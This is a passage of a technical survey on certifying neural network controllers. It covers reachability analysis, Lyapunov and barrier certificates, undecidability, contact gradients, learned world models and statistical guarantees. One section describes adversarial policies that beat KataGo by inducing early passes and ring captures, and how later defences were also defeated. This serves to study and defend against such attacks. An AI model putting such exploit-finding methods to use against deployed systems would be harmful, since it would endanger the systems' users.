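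The loop can also include people. One ARCH benchmark concerns a related system that advises pilots to climb or descend. An aircraft is descending towards another about 130 feet below it, and must not come within 100 feet of it vertically during the next ten seconds. If the aircraft starts out descending at 19.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach can prove it safe even if the pilot always responds with the least helpful acceleration the rules permit. At 22.5 feet per second, it is safe if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted range, but not if the pilot always chooses the least helpful acceleration. At 25.5 feet per second, it is unsafe in both cases.

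### A condition to check at every state

Reachability analysis covers a fixed period, and its errors grow with the length of that period. A Lyapunov function can show that a system eventually settles down, without the need to follow it through time. It is like the height of a marble in a bowl. If the marble is always losing height, it must come to rest at the bottom, whatever path it takes.

The tutorial by Li and colleagues gives the conditions for a system that moves in steps. A function V must satisfy:

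- V = 0 at the target state, and V > 0 at every other state;
- V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x) for every state x other than the target.

For the robot on the track, V(x) = |x| meets both conditions because every move halves the distance to the charging point. Each condition involves at most one step, so no error carries over from one step to the next. If the conditions hold only in a limited region, the guarantee applies to starting states from which the system cannot leave that region.

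A barrier certificate uses the same idea to prove that a system never enters an unsafe state. It is a function B that is at most zero at every starting state and positive at every unsafe one. The proof must show that B never rises from zero or below to a positive value.

A car that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs v²/10 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second. If the car is d metres from a wall, a suitable barrier is B = v²/10 − d. At 30 metres per second the stopping distance is 90 metres, so B is positive if the wall is closer than that. B stays constant during full braking because the stopping distance and the distance to the wall shrink at the same rate. A proof of safety therefore only has to show that the controller brakes fully whenever B reaches zero.

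Both kinds of certificate turn a question about all future time into an inequality over a region of states, which verifiers can handle. Li and colleagues combine the controller π, the dynamics f and the certificate V into one formula, V(x) − V(f(x, π(x))), and use α,β-CROWN to prove that it is positive, just as one would prove that a classifier's margin is positive.

Finding V is the hard part, since no general method exists. A common approach is to train a second network as a candidate. If the verifier finds a state where the candidate violates a condition, that state is added to the training data and the process repeats.

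*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026), a recent program of this kind, uses a ReLU network for V, which divides the space of states into regions with flat sides. Within each region V is linear, so its lowest value is at a corner, and checking the corners is enough to prove that V is positive. The slope of V is also constant within each region, so the second condition depends only on the dynamics and is much easier to bound than a combination of V and the dynamics.

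With this method, Yarbrough and colleagues proved in 77 seconds that an epidemic model with ten state variables always settles. A rival tool, FOSSIL, reached its one-hour limit on every version with eight or more variables. But that model has no neural controller. The largest system with one is a robot arm with two joints and four state variables, for which training and proof together took 53 minutes. Hyperlyve checked the finished V for the arm in 143 seconds, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, the two best tools in the 2026 contest, failed to finish within an hour.

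Checking the conditions for such a V is still hard in the worst case. Yarbrough and colleagues proved that it is co-NP-complete, the counterpart of NP-completeness for proving that no counterexample exists. The number of regions can also grow very fast. One aircraft controller with eight inputs and 512 hidden units had 6.4 million.

The proofs also don't cover what the system does in a tiny area around the target. V stops decreasing at the target, and close to it the decrease is too small to distinguish from rounding error. Hyperlyve excludes states within 0.000001 of the target, while the other tools in the comparison use cutoffs between about 0.0001 and 0.1.

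A more important restriction is that the dynamics must be known and smooth. Yarbrough and colleagues check that V decreases inside the regions but not on the edges between them, so in principle a system could circle along those edges forever without V falling. Their proof rules this out because the edges meet at sharp corners, which a smoothly moving system cannot follow. That argument fails for a system that can change direction abruptly, such as a robot hand that strikes an object.

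## Why is certification so hard when the environment is unknown and non-differentiable?

A proof about infinitely many states needs a way to extend what is known about one state to others. Equations describing the environment allow this, and so does a limit on how much the outcome can change between nearby states. An unknown environment that responds in jumps provides neither, so testing one state proves nothing about the states around it. If other agents also react to the network, even a long record of safe behaviour may not predict what happens in the next encounter. These difficulties often occur together, but they have different remedies, and a system with only one of them may be manageable.

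A ball thrown at a wall shows all three. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) uses this as a simple example of physical contact. Suppose someone throws a ball from the ground at 10 metres per second towards a wall 5 metres away and 2.5 metres high. At 45°, the ball just clears the wall and lands 10 metres away. At a slightly smaller angle, it hits the wall and drops to the ground 5 metres away. (This ignores air resistance and rounds gravity to 10 metres per second squared.)

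A thrower who doesn't know about the wall cannot calculate any of this. Because the landing point jumps by 5 metres, the thrower also can't use a good throw at 45.1° to predict the result of a throw at 44.9°. And if a goalkeeper replaces the wall, the throws that worked yesterday may be the ones that fail today.

| Difficulty | What it prevents | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown equations | Propagating bounds from one state to the next | The equations or code, or a model with a proven limit on its error |
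| Jumps | Extending a safe test to nearby states | An exact rule for where the jumps are, so that a verifier can treat each side separately |
| A reacting opponent | Treating past encounters as typical of future ones | A proof that covers every move the opponent could make |

### How many tests would be enough?

Suppose a system has one input between 0 and 1 and fails only in an interval of width w, in an unknown position. Outside the interval, it behaves the same everywhere. A tester tries n inputs, and all of them pass. These inputs divide the range into at most n + 1 gaps whose widths add up to 1, so at least one gap has a width of 1/(n + 1) or more. If w is smaller than 1/(n + 1), the whole failure interval could fit inside that gap, where all n tests would miss it. A million tests can therefore miss a failure that covers almost a millionth of the range.

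Choosing each test based on earlier results does not help. As long as every test passes, the tester sees the same results as from a flawless system, so they choose the same tests and leave the same gaps. Random tests hit an interval of a given width with a known probability, but not with certainty.

A known Lipschitz constant L rules out such hidden failures. A test with a safety margin of γ covers a distance of γ/L on either side, so if every test has at least this margin, L/2γ tests cover the whole range. With d inputs, a grid needs

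(L/2γ)^d tests,

if distance means the largest change in any one input. When L/2γ is 10, one input takes ten tests. Twelve inputs, as many as the quadrotor has state variables, take 10¹². A simulator that ran a thousand tests per second would need about 32 years.

If the system can jump at an unknown point, the Lipschitz constant L is infinite. Each test then covers only the input tested, so no finite grid of tests is enough. A smooth system is just as hard to test if nobody knows a value for L.

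Kinks don't cause this problem. The grid argument uses L and doesn't need derivatives, so it works even if nobody knows where the kinks are. If the formula is known, a kink is no harder to handle than a ReLU. For example, many simulators model contact as a stiff spring. The force is zero until two objects overlap, then k times the depth d of the overlap, which is k × ReLU(d).

Even the jump in the ball's landing point is easy to handle if we know where the wall is. We can calculate that the ball clears the wall at angles from 45° to about 72°, and a simple formula gives the landing point on each side of those limits. "Non-differentiable" is therefore a poor name for the problem, which comes from jumps in unknown places.

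### When nobody has the equations

Bound propagation needs a formula for every step, but reinforcement learning environments usually don't have one that the verifier can use. *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) addresses this problem with a model of the environment learned from experience. Their method, CAROL, propagates intervals through the controller and the learned model together. At each step it widens the predicted set of states by ε to allow for errors in the model.

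Yang and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a small example in which the equations are known. The state starts at 1, the controller's action equals the state it observes, and each action is added to the state. The reward at each step is the state plus the action. With perfect observations, the total reward over two steps averages 6. If an attacker can shift each observation by up to 0.5, the first action lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so the next state averages between 1.5 and 2.5 and the second action between 1 and 3. The total reward therefore averages at least 4, whatever the attacker does within that limit.

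With a learned model, such a bound also depends on how accurate the model is. CAROL's guarantee assumes that the model's error at each step stays within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Over T steps, the chance of at least one error above ε can reach 1 − (1 − δ)^T. If δ is 0.001, that is about 10% after 100 steps and 63% after 1,000.

Later tools are faster but have the same limitation. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* (Shen and Chou, 2026) computes reachable sets quickly enough for a robot to use them while planning its next moves, and tests this on systems with up to 72 dimensions. In one task, the robot pushes a T-shaped block across a table, and the planner relies on a neural network that has learned how the block moves. The reachable sets are guaranteed to contain every state that this network predicts for the allowed disturbances, but the real block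 may move differently.

When an environment has jumps, a continuous model of it makes errors that more data cannot remove. As the throwing angle passes 45°, the true landing point jumps from 5 to 10 metres, but a continuous model must pass through every distance in between. Somewhere near 45°, its error must therefore be at least about 2.5 metres, half the size of the jump. A verifier that uses a single ε for all states, as CAROL does, would have to add this much uncertainty to every prediction unless its model represents the jump explicitly.

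### When the rules are known but the cases multiply

If the equations and switching rules are known, a verifier can follow each side of a jump separately. When the set of possible states straddles a switching point, the verifier splits the set in two and continues with both parts. Each part may reach another switching point and need splitting again.

*RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) describes how quickly the number of possible paths grows for a machine controlled by ordinary software. If the program has k branches and runs H times, it can take k^H paths. With three branches and ten runs per second, five seconds of operation allow 3⁵⁰ paths, or about 7 × 10²³.

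Many of these paths are physically impossible or clearly safe, and RampoNN discards them in large groups where it can. It first computes which control signals each branch can produce. It then bounds the resulting motion for a group of paths together, drops the group if every path in it is safe, and searches the rest for a real failure. On a water tank and a car engine, this cut the time to find failures by up to 98%. But RampoNN represents the physics with a neural network, and Tsujio and colleagues assume that a limit on that network's error has already been supplied.

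Verification tools for neural controllers have rarely been tested on systems with jumps. None of the twelve closed-loop benchmarks that Sasaki and colleagues report for 2026 involves contact between objects. One of them, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend, switches between nine networks depending on its previous advice. CORA doesn't support systems with several controllers and separate time steps, so its developers had to write a special algorithm for that benchmark.

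### Questions that no program can always answer

For some systems with known rules, even unlimited computing time is not enough for certification. The hybrid automaton is the standard model of a system that changes both continuously and in sudden jumps. It has a finite number of modes, and in each mode a set of real-valued variables changes according to that mode's law. Other rules determine when the system may switch modes and which variables it then resets. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) gives the example of a water tank controlled by a valve. The water level falls by 2 to 4 centimetres per second with the valve in one position and rises by 1 to 3 centimetres per second with it in the other.

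To prove such a system safe, a verifier must show that it can never reach an unsafe state. This reachability question is undecidable for hybrid automata in general, which means that no program can answer it correctly for all of them. Henzinger and colleagues prove this using two-counter machines, simple programs that can only add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, or check whether a counter is zero, yet can imitate any computer program. No program can determine for every two-counter machine whether it will ever stop, so reachability is undecidable for any class of hybrid automata that can imitate these machines.

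Water tanks can show how the imitation works. A level of 1 metre stands for the number 0, half a metre for 1, a quarter of a metre for 2, and so on. To add 1, the system drains the tank at 2 centimetres per second while filling an empty tank at 1 centimetre per second, and closes both valves when the first tank is empty. The second tank then holds half the original level. Draining at 1 centimetre per second and filling at 2 doubles the level, which subtracts 1. With enough tanks and valves, such a system can run any program. Predicting whether a certain valve will ever open then means predicting whether the program will ever stop.

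Some kinds of hybrid automata are decidable. The simplest are timed automata, in which every variable is a clock. Henzinger and colleagues extended this result to automata whose variables change at rates within fixed ranges, under two conditions. The rules must never compare variables whose rates differ, and the system must reset a variable whenever its range of rates changes. The tanks violate the second condition, because closing a valve stops the flow without resetting the water level. Most machines violate it too. When a robot's hand strikes a table, its speed changes suddenly, but its position doesn't reset.

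A very small change can make a decidable system undecidable. For example, adding a single stopwatch (a clock that can pause) to a timed automaton makes reachability undecidable. *An undecidable problem for timed automata* (1999) shows that reachability can be undecidable even with ordinary clocks. It is decidable if the times in the switching rules are rational numbers, but not if they may be 1 and √2.

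Undecidability matters less for short periods. For systems like the water tank, a tool can compute exactly which states are reachable after any fixed number of steps. Given enough steps, it will find any failure that can occur, but it may run forever if the system is safe. Henzinger and colleagues note that the tool HyTech used this procedure successfully on examples of practical interest. For a proof that covers only a few seconds, the number of cases is usually a greater obstacle than undecidability.

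### What contact does to gradients

Verifiers can prove properties without gradients, but many attacks need gradients to find failures, and certified training needs them to adjust the weights. Some simulators can supply gradients for both, but near a discontinuity these gradients can be wrong without any warning.

Suh and colleagues compare two ways of estimating how a control setting θ affects the average outcome when each trial adds random noise w to θ. The first-order method averages the gradients that the simulator computes in each trial. The zeroth-order method uses only the outcomes, multiplying each one by that trial's noise, dividing by the noise variance, and averaging the results.

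Suppose the outcome is 0 when θ + w is negative and 1 otherwise, where w is Gaussian noise, like a ball that either hits a wall or clears it. With θ = 0 and a noise standard deviation of 1, raising θ slightly increases the average outcome at a rate of about 0.4. The zeroth-order method gives this answer on average. The first-order method estimates zero because every trial lands on a flat part, where the gradient is zero. Unreliable estimates are usually detected by how much the trials vary, but here every trial gives the same result, so that check misses the error.

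Replacing the jump with a steep ramp hardly helps. If the outcome rises from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.001, the gradient on the ramp is 1,000, but only about one trial in 2,500 lands there. With 1,000 trials, there is a two-in-three chance that none does, and the estimate is again exactly zero. Suh and colleagues call this "empirical bias". They note that narrower ramps make simulated friction more realistic but make this problem worse.

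In one of their experiments, a block had to push another block to a target, and a spring represented the contact between them. The first-order method learned better when the spring was soft (k = 10), but the zeroth-order method learned better when it was stiff (k = 1,000). In another experiment, a ball had to strike a pivoting bar as effectively as possible. Following the first-order gradient improved the hit until the ball missed the bar altogether, and the method could not recover.

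A gradient-based attack may stop on a flat region right next to a failure and miss it, which makes the system look robust. Certified training has a related problem when an interval of possible inputs includes a point where the outcome jumps between 0 and 1. The bounds on the outcome are then 0 and 1, and they stay there when the weights change slightly. The loss therefore doesn't indicate which way to move the weights until the whole interval is on one side of the jump.

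It is less clear how often this causes trouble in practice. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, repeated the earlier experiments and confirmed that first-order gradients can look precise while being wrong. On standard robotics tasks, however, they got strong results by weighting whichever estimate varied less at each time step more heavily, without checking for jumps. Noise in the gradients seems to have been a bigger obstacle on those tasks than hidden errors.

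*Bundled Contact Gradients* (Aditya, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also reduces this noise, in a simulator with stiff contact used to train a humanoid robot. Whenever a foot hits the ground hard enough, the simulator runs several copies of the robot with slightly different foot positions and speeds, and averages the results. The robot learned with fewer trials and in less time than with PPO, a common method that doesn't use the simulator's gradients. The learned movements also worked on a real Unitree G1 without further training.

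This method still needs contact that is steep but continuous. Aditya and colleagues explain that averaging derivatives generally cannot recover the effect of a true jump, since the derivatives on both sides contain no information about it. The result is useful for training robots, but it doesn't help certify them, because a well-trained controller can still fail in states that nobody has tried.

### Is the real world smooth at a fine enough scale?

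Jumps may exist only in simplified models, since real balls and walls are slightly soft and real edges are slightly round. If the top of the wall is rounded, the landing point changes very rapidly but continuously from 5 to 10 metres. The Lipschitz constant is then finite, so a finite number of tests is enough in principle.

That number can still be impractically large. If a realistically hard contact makes L a thousand times as large as in the twelve-input example, so that L/2γ is 10,000, the grid needs 10⁴⁸ tests instead of 10¹². The tester still has to know L in advance.

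Knowing the exact equations doesn't remove the steepness either. If a robot can't control its throwing angle precisely enough to tell whether the ball will clear the wall, both landing points are possible, so a correct reachable set must include both. The rounded edge only adds the points between them.

The objection seems stronger against undecidability, because the water tanks compute correctly only if every level is exact. Researchers had hoped that reachability would become decidable if systems could not distinguish between trajectories that are close enough together. Henzinger and Raskin (2000) showed in *Robust Undecidability of Timed and Hybrid Systems* that it remains undecidable, by rebuilding the proof so that each computation corresponds to a tube of similar trajectories instead of a single exact one.

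Rounding to a precision fixed in advance, by contrast, often does make such questions decidable, as Henzinger and Raskin note. The tubes in their proof may be as thin as necessary, whereas rounding sets a single limit on precision. Bak and Tran used this kind of rounding for ACAS Xu, but their proof holds only for a system that rounds in the same way.

Some jumps are not smooth at any scale. A program either takes a branch or it doesn't, and a collision-avoidance system advises either a climb or a descent. Moves in a board game are also discrete.

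### Opponents who adapt

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. The rules are short, exact and public, so nothing about the environment is unknown. Programs have long played far better than any human. Go programs are therefore a good test of whether strong play and complete rules are enough to make a system robust.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that even superhuman Go programs can be vulnerable to adversarial opponents. They attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, which had learned by playing against itself and looks ahead before each move. They trained an adversary by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network for its response in any position, but it could not see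 the weights or use their gradients.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. The researchers added a rule to prevent this and trained a new adversary, which led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured it. The new adversary was trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, yet it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength. It still won 72% of games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

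Human amateurs could beat the adversary, but it had found situations that KataGo misjudged and that rarely arose when KataGo played against itself. Human experts could learn the adversary's strategy and use it to beat several superhuman programs.

A program's exploitability is its weakness against its best possible opponent. Wang and colleagues explain that researchers can compute it exactly for some small games but not for Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. A successful adversary proves a minimum level of exploitability, but a program that withstands one adversary may still lose to a better one.

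Defending against the known attack did not solve the problem. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences. For the first, KataGo's developer had already added positions with such rings to its training. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary, but after further training against this program, the adversary won 92% of games. The second defence put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo then learned to defend against it. The third was a new program that used a different type of network, a vision transformer, and ring attacks beat that one too.

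The table shows how the first two defences held up against newly trained adversaries. More search generally makes KataGo stronger, and 64 steps per move are enough for superhuman play.

| Defence | New adversary | KataGo's search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, version of December 2023 | Gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly | 512 | 91% |
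| Training on ring positions, version of May 2024 | Uses a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |

After the nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games against the attackers it had trained with. Anyone who tested it only against those attackers would have thought it nearly safe, but the separately trained attacker won 81% of games with less than 5% of the computation that KataGo had used. The failure again lay in the gap between tests, and here an opponent was actively looking for it.

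The defences made some attacks less reliable, especially when KataGo searched longer. The attackers also needed a copy of the program to practise on, which a real opponent may not have. But keeping the program secret offers only limited protection, because the original attack also worked against Go programs that the adversary had never trained against.

The same pattern appears outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack on a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Training the network against the attacker cut the attack's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%. A new attacker, trained from scratch against the improved network, then found a different weakness.

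A proof that covers every possible move would end this cycle, and it is feasible when the other agent has few options. In the benchmark that Sasaki and colleagues describe, the pilot can choose from at most three accelerations at each of ten steps. That makes at most 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences, so a computer can check every one from a given starting state.

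## What can still be guaranteed when the environment can only be sampled?

Engineers who can only run an environment and record what happens can still obtain guarantees, but each guarantee relies on an assumption in place of the equations a proof would use. How useful the guarantee is depends on whether anyone can check that assumption. Engineers can learn a model of the environment and verify the controller against it, count failures over many trials, add noise to what the controller observes, or check each action just before it takes effect. None of these methods needs gradients from the environment or strictly requires it to be continuous.

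### Proofs about a learned model

CAROL, the method by Yang and colleagues that widens each prediction by ε to allow for model error, trains the model and the controller together. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current controller in the environment and train the model on the recorded transitions.
2. Generate further experience with the model, and use it to improve the controller in the ordinary way.
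3. From a recorded state, compute the reward that the model predicts without an attack, and a lower bound on the reward under any allowed change to the observations.
4. Adjust the controller to shrink the difference between the two.

Training uses interval bounds and looks only one step ahead. For the final certificates, the team switched to CROWN.

CAROL was tested on four simulated robots in MuJoCo, all of which move by pushing off the ground. The table shows the average total reward over 100 episodes. "Ordinary" is the learning method CAROL builds on, without the robustness penalty. "Best rival" is the better of two methods, SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO, which limit an attack's effect only on single steps.

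| Robot | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, attacked | CAROL, no attack | CAROL, attacked | Best rival, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,246 | 2,874 | 3,290 | 3,201 | 3,214 |
| Ant | 4,052 | 406 | 5,697 | 5,362 | 5,327 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,706 | 2,315 | 5,822 | 3,962 | 3,410 |
| Walker2d | 3,816 | 3,617 | 3,784 | 3,774 | 4,444 |

These rewards were measured under one kind of attack, so they don't guarantee performance under others. CAROL's controllers also had better certified rewards than the rivals' did, even when the team checked them all against five separately trained models. But the main certificates allow each observation to change by only 1/255, which is 13 to 19 times less than in training. They also cover only short periods. An episode can last 1,000 steps, but the certified reward was already poor at 10 steps for Ant and at 20 for HalfCheetah.

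The theorem behind CAROL shows how model error enters the guarantee. Let δ be the chance that the model's error exceeds ε at a given step. Over T steps, the true worst-case reward is, with high probability, at least

computed bound − sampling error − (1 − (1 − δ)^T) × C.

The sampling error arises because the computed bound is an average over randomly chosen runs. C bounds the damage when the model's error exceeds ε. It is proportional to the model's largest error anywhere and can grow very fast with T. If the model and controller together can double a difference at each step, the growth factor in C is about 1,000 for ten steps and about a million for twenty.

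Yang and colleagues set δ to 0.1, so the last term is 0.65 × C after ten steps. Their reported certified rewards are the computed bounds before either deduction. They also measured ε on held-out data, which shows how accurate the model is in states like those in the data, but the theorem requires the limit to hold at every state. A jump in the environment makes that requirement harder to meet because it keeps the largest error high however much data the model receives.

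Setting the model error to zero raised the certified rewards but left the general pattern much the same. Long periods would therefore remain hard to certify even with a perfect model, because the bounds still loosen and the attacker's influence still accumulates.

### A neural network in place of the camera

Engineers may know exactly how an aircraft rolls along a runway and still have no formula for what its camera will see. Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) replaced the camera with a second neural network in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. In their test case, an aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second and steers using a camera on its wing. The controller receives greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels. The originals were colour images of 200 by 360 pixels, according to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control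 Systems* (2024).

The replacement is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that another network cannot distinguish from real ones. The team trained it on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, then trained a smaller network to imitate it. The generator takes four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading, and two "latent" numbers that account for other variation, such as whether a painted dash is in view. Connecting the generator to the controller produces one network with four inputs instead of 128, so a verifier can divide the input space into small regions.

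Katz and colleagues divided the aircraft's possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they bounded the steering angle and found which cells the aircraft could enter next. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it, as long as its initial heading is reasonably close to the runway's direction. They also proved that it reaches the area near the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there.

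Both proofs cover only images that the generator can produce. To test the generator, the team used a verifier to find the closest image it could produce to each training image. This test can detect a failure to learn the training data, but not conditions missing from that data. All the training images came from one 200-metre stretch of runway. The team also cut the range of the latent numbers from ±1 to ±0.8 after the first verification results showed distorted images near the ends of the range. Excluding unrealistic images was reasonable, but it meant that the team doing the proof decided which images it had to cover.

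*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) makes the latent variables represent physical quantities such as lighting, so a range of latent values corresponds to a range of conditions that a person can understand and question.

Akinwande and colleagues also completed a proof that an earlier tool had left unfinished, using the GAN from the original benchmark. In this benchmark, a car must stop before it hits a stationary obstacle. The car starts up to 60 metres away at up to 30 metres per second, and the benchmark divides these starting states into 10,000 cells. The earlier tool had left 38% of the cells undecided. Akinwande's team proved 6,536 cells safe and found a failure in each of the other 3,464, in 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. Most of these failures are unavoidable, because the car can brake at 7.93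 metres per second squared at most, and at that rate no controller could stop it in time from about 31% of the starting states.

They have so far settled just over 80% of the cells using their own model of a colour camera. To do this, they replaced the benchmark's perception network, which estimates the distance to the obstacle, with a simpler one whose average error was more than twice as large. They acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their model to the camera. The "camera" in both projects is itself a simulator, so there is a further gap between these results and a real car or aircraft.

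Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, remove the latent numbers. They argue that latent numbers without physical meaning make a verifier consider images that the camera would never produce. Their model produces exactly one image for each state, and they train it so that the controller responds to this image as it would to the real one. On four control tasks, the resulting bounds were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN. But with only one image per state, the bounds don't cover changes in lighting or weather, so the approach suits a factory with constant lighting better than a road.

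### Counting failures

A different strategy is to ignore how the environment works and count how often the system fails. Suppose it fails in a fraction p of all cases. The chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). If n trials have all succeeded, we can therefore say with confidence 1 − δ that p is at most about

ln(1/δ)/n.

For 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so bounding the failure rate at 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and bounding it at 1 in a million takes about 3 million. At one minute per trial, a real robot would need almost six years to complete 3 million trials. A simulator that completes a thousand trials per second would need 50 minutes, but the bound would then apply only to the simulator.

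Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% requires only 2.3 times as many trials. If one of n trials fails, the method still gives a 95% bound, but it rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

The formula does not depend on the size of the network, the number of state variables, or whether the environment has jumps. A grid of tests for a system with twelve inputs could need 10¹² points, while 3,000 random trials support the same statistical claim for one input or for twelve. However, random trials can only limit how often failures are likely to occur; they cannot show that none exist. In the ACAS Xu simulations by Bak and Tran, near-collisions at changing altitudes occurred about once in 21 million encounters. A batch of 1.5 million encounters without one would correctly support a rate below 1 in 500,000, even though the networks can steer an aircraft into a near-collision.

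The same number of trials can also bound a measurement. Suppose a robot completes 3,000 trials and never comes closer than 20 centimetres to an obstacle. With 95% confidence, it will come closer than that in at most 1 in 1,000 future trials. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) points out that this result, due to Wilks, does not limit how much closer the robot might come in those trials, and uses extreme value statistics to estimate how much.

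One method applies sampling to neural networks rather than environments. It runs a network on random inputs to estimate the ranges of its hidden units, and these estimates are tighter than the ranges that bound propagation computes. With them, a verifier could certify robustness to changes up to 3.62 times as large as with worst-case methods, but with at least 99% confidence instead of certainty.

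Sampling becomes far more expensive when the aim is to find every region that a system can reach, including improbable ones. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, calculated how many random runs it takes to map the reachable set to within a distance r everywhere. Let n be the number of state variables and R the radius of a ball with the same volume as the starting set. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the equations of motion, so that two neighbouring paths can move apart by a factor of up to e^(LT) in time T. For some systems, every method that uses independent random runs needs at least

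(e^(LT)·R/r)ⁿ / 2ⁿ⁺¹ × ln(1/(2δ))

of them to succeed with probability 1 − δ. If R is ten times r, LT is 1 and δ is 5%, this is about 39,000 runs for four state variables and 4.6 × 10¹³ for twelve. Doubling the time covered multiplies the second figure by another 160,000. In their experiments, choosing the starting states more cleverly reduced the number of runs but not how fast it grew with the number of variables.

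Even these figures assume a finite L, so the theory offers no number for a system that can jump.

### Conformal and scenario methods

Conformal prediction adds a statistical error margin to any predictor. Suppose an engineer tests a learned model of the environment on 99 transitions that were not used to train it, then sorts the errors by size. If the next transition comes from the same source, the model's error on it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. That error therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest test error, which the engineer can use as the margin around every prediction.

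This reasoning requires only that the old and new cases are exchangeable, which means that any order of them is equally likely. The margin is valid even if the model is poor and the environment jumps. However, a jump can fall within the 10% of cases that a 90% margin can miss. If only 2% of throws send the ball close enough to the top of the wall to make the model's prediction wrong, the margin may not account for the wall at all.

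Consecutive steps of one run are not exchangeable, because each state depends on the one before. An engineer could allow a 0.1% chance of a miss at each of 50 steps, which keeps the chance of any miss during the run to at most 5%, but the margins would often be unnecessarily wide. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, instead give each complete run a single score, since whole runs from the same source are exchangeable. They multiply the error at each step by a weight, chosen to keep the margins narrow, and take the largest result.

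Ma and colleagues then use the learned model to compute reachable sets, which they widen by the conformal margins. These margins replace CAROL's ε, but their guarantee doesn't assume smooth dynamics or a particular kind of model. A further statistical bound accounts for the unknown distribution of starting states. The researchers also train the controller to stay provably safe for longer. In seven control tasks, including balancing a pole and flying a drone, their controllers had stronger safety guarantees than those of competing methods and still earned high rewards.

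The basic conformal guarantee is an average over all the test samples an engineer might have drawn. With 99 transitions, a margin meant to cover 90% of cases may cover from about 84% to 95%, depending on which transitions were drawn. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) uses a stricter version that guarantees, with a stated confidence, the coverage for the particular sample drawn. The paper applies the margin to the model's predictions instead of the reachable sets, because prediction errors depend less on which controller and starting states an engineer chooses.

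Scenario methods apply similar reasoning to a shape. Suppose an engineer runs a system n times and draws the smallest box that contains all the final states. With six state variables, the box has twelve sides, and each side normally touches one final state. If the engineer adds one more run and redraws the box, at most twelve of the n + 1 runs determine where its sides are. The new run falls outside the original box only if it is one of those twelve. The chance of this is at most 12/(n + 1), so about 12,000 runs are enough to bring it down to 1 in 1,000. More flexible shapes can fit the data more closely, but more runs determine their boundaries, so they need larger samples.

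### When the next case is not like the sample

All these statistical guarantees assume that future cases come from the same source as the trials. An attacker breaks this assumption by choosing the cases. If a system fails in 1 case out of 1,000 and an attacker can find and reproduce that case, the failure rate under attack is 100%. KataGo's losses to adversaries trained against it show how far the failure rate under attack can exceed the rate in ordinary trials.

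Adding known attacks to the sample does not fix this, because the resulting bound covers future attacks only if attackers keep choosing from the same mixture of attacks, and KataGo's attackers did not.

A change in the environment can also invalidate a guarantee based on sampling, even if no one intends it. Suppose 3,000 trials without a failure support a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000, and then the robot moves to a building where 2% of its encounters are of a kind absent from the trials. If it fails in all of these, the bound rises to about 21 in 1,000. Updating the controller can invalidate the sample too, because a new controller takes the system into different states, so the engineer has to collect new trials after every update.

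If at most a fraction d of the cases in a new environment differ from those in the sample, the failure rate can rise by at most d. But estimating d reliably requires knowing a good deal about the new environment already.

### Adding noise to what the controller sees

Some guarantees hold against an attacker even when the environment is a black box, as long as the attacker can only tamper with the observations. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) and *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2022) both adapted randomized smoothing to controllers.

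In policy smoothing, the controller adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each observation before choosing an action. The engineer runs many complete episodes and records how often the total reward exceeds some threshold. Call this probability p. Now suppose an attacker alters the observations, and let B be the combined ℓ2 length of all the changes over the episode. The probability of exceeding the threshold is then still at least

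Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

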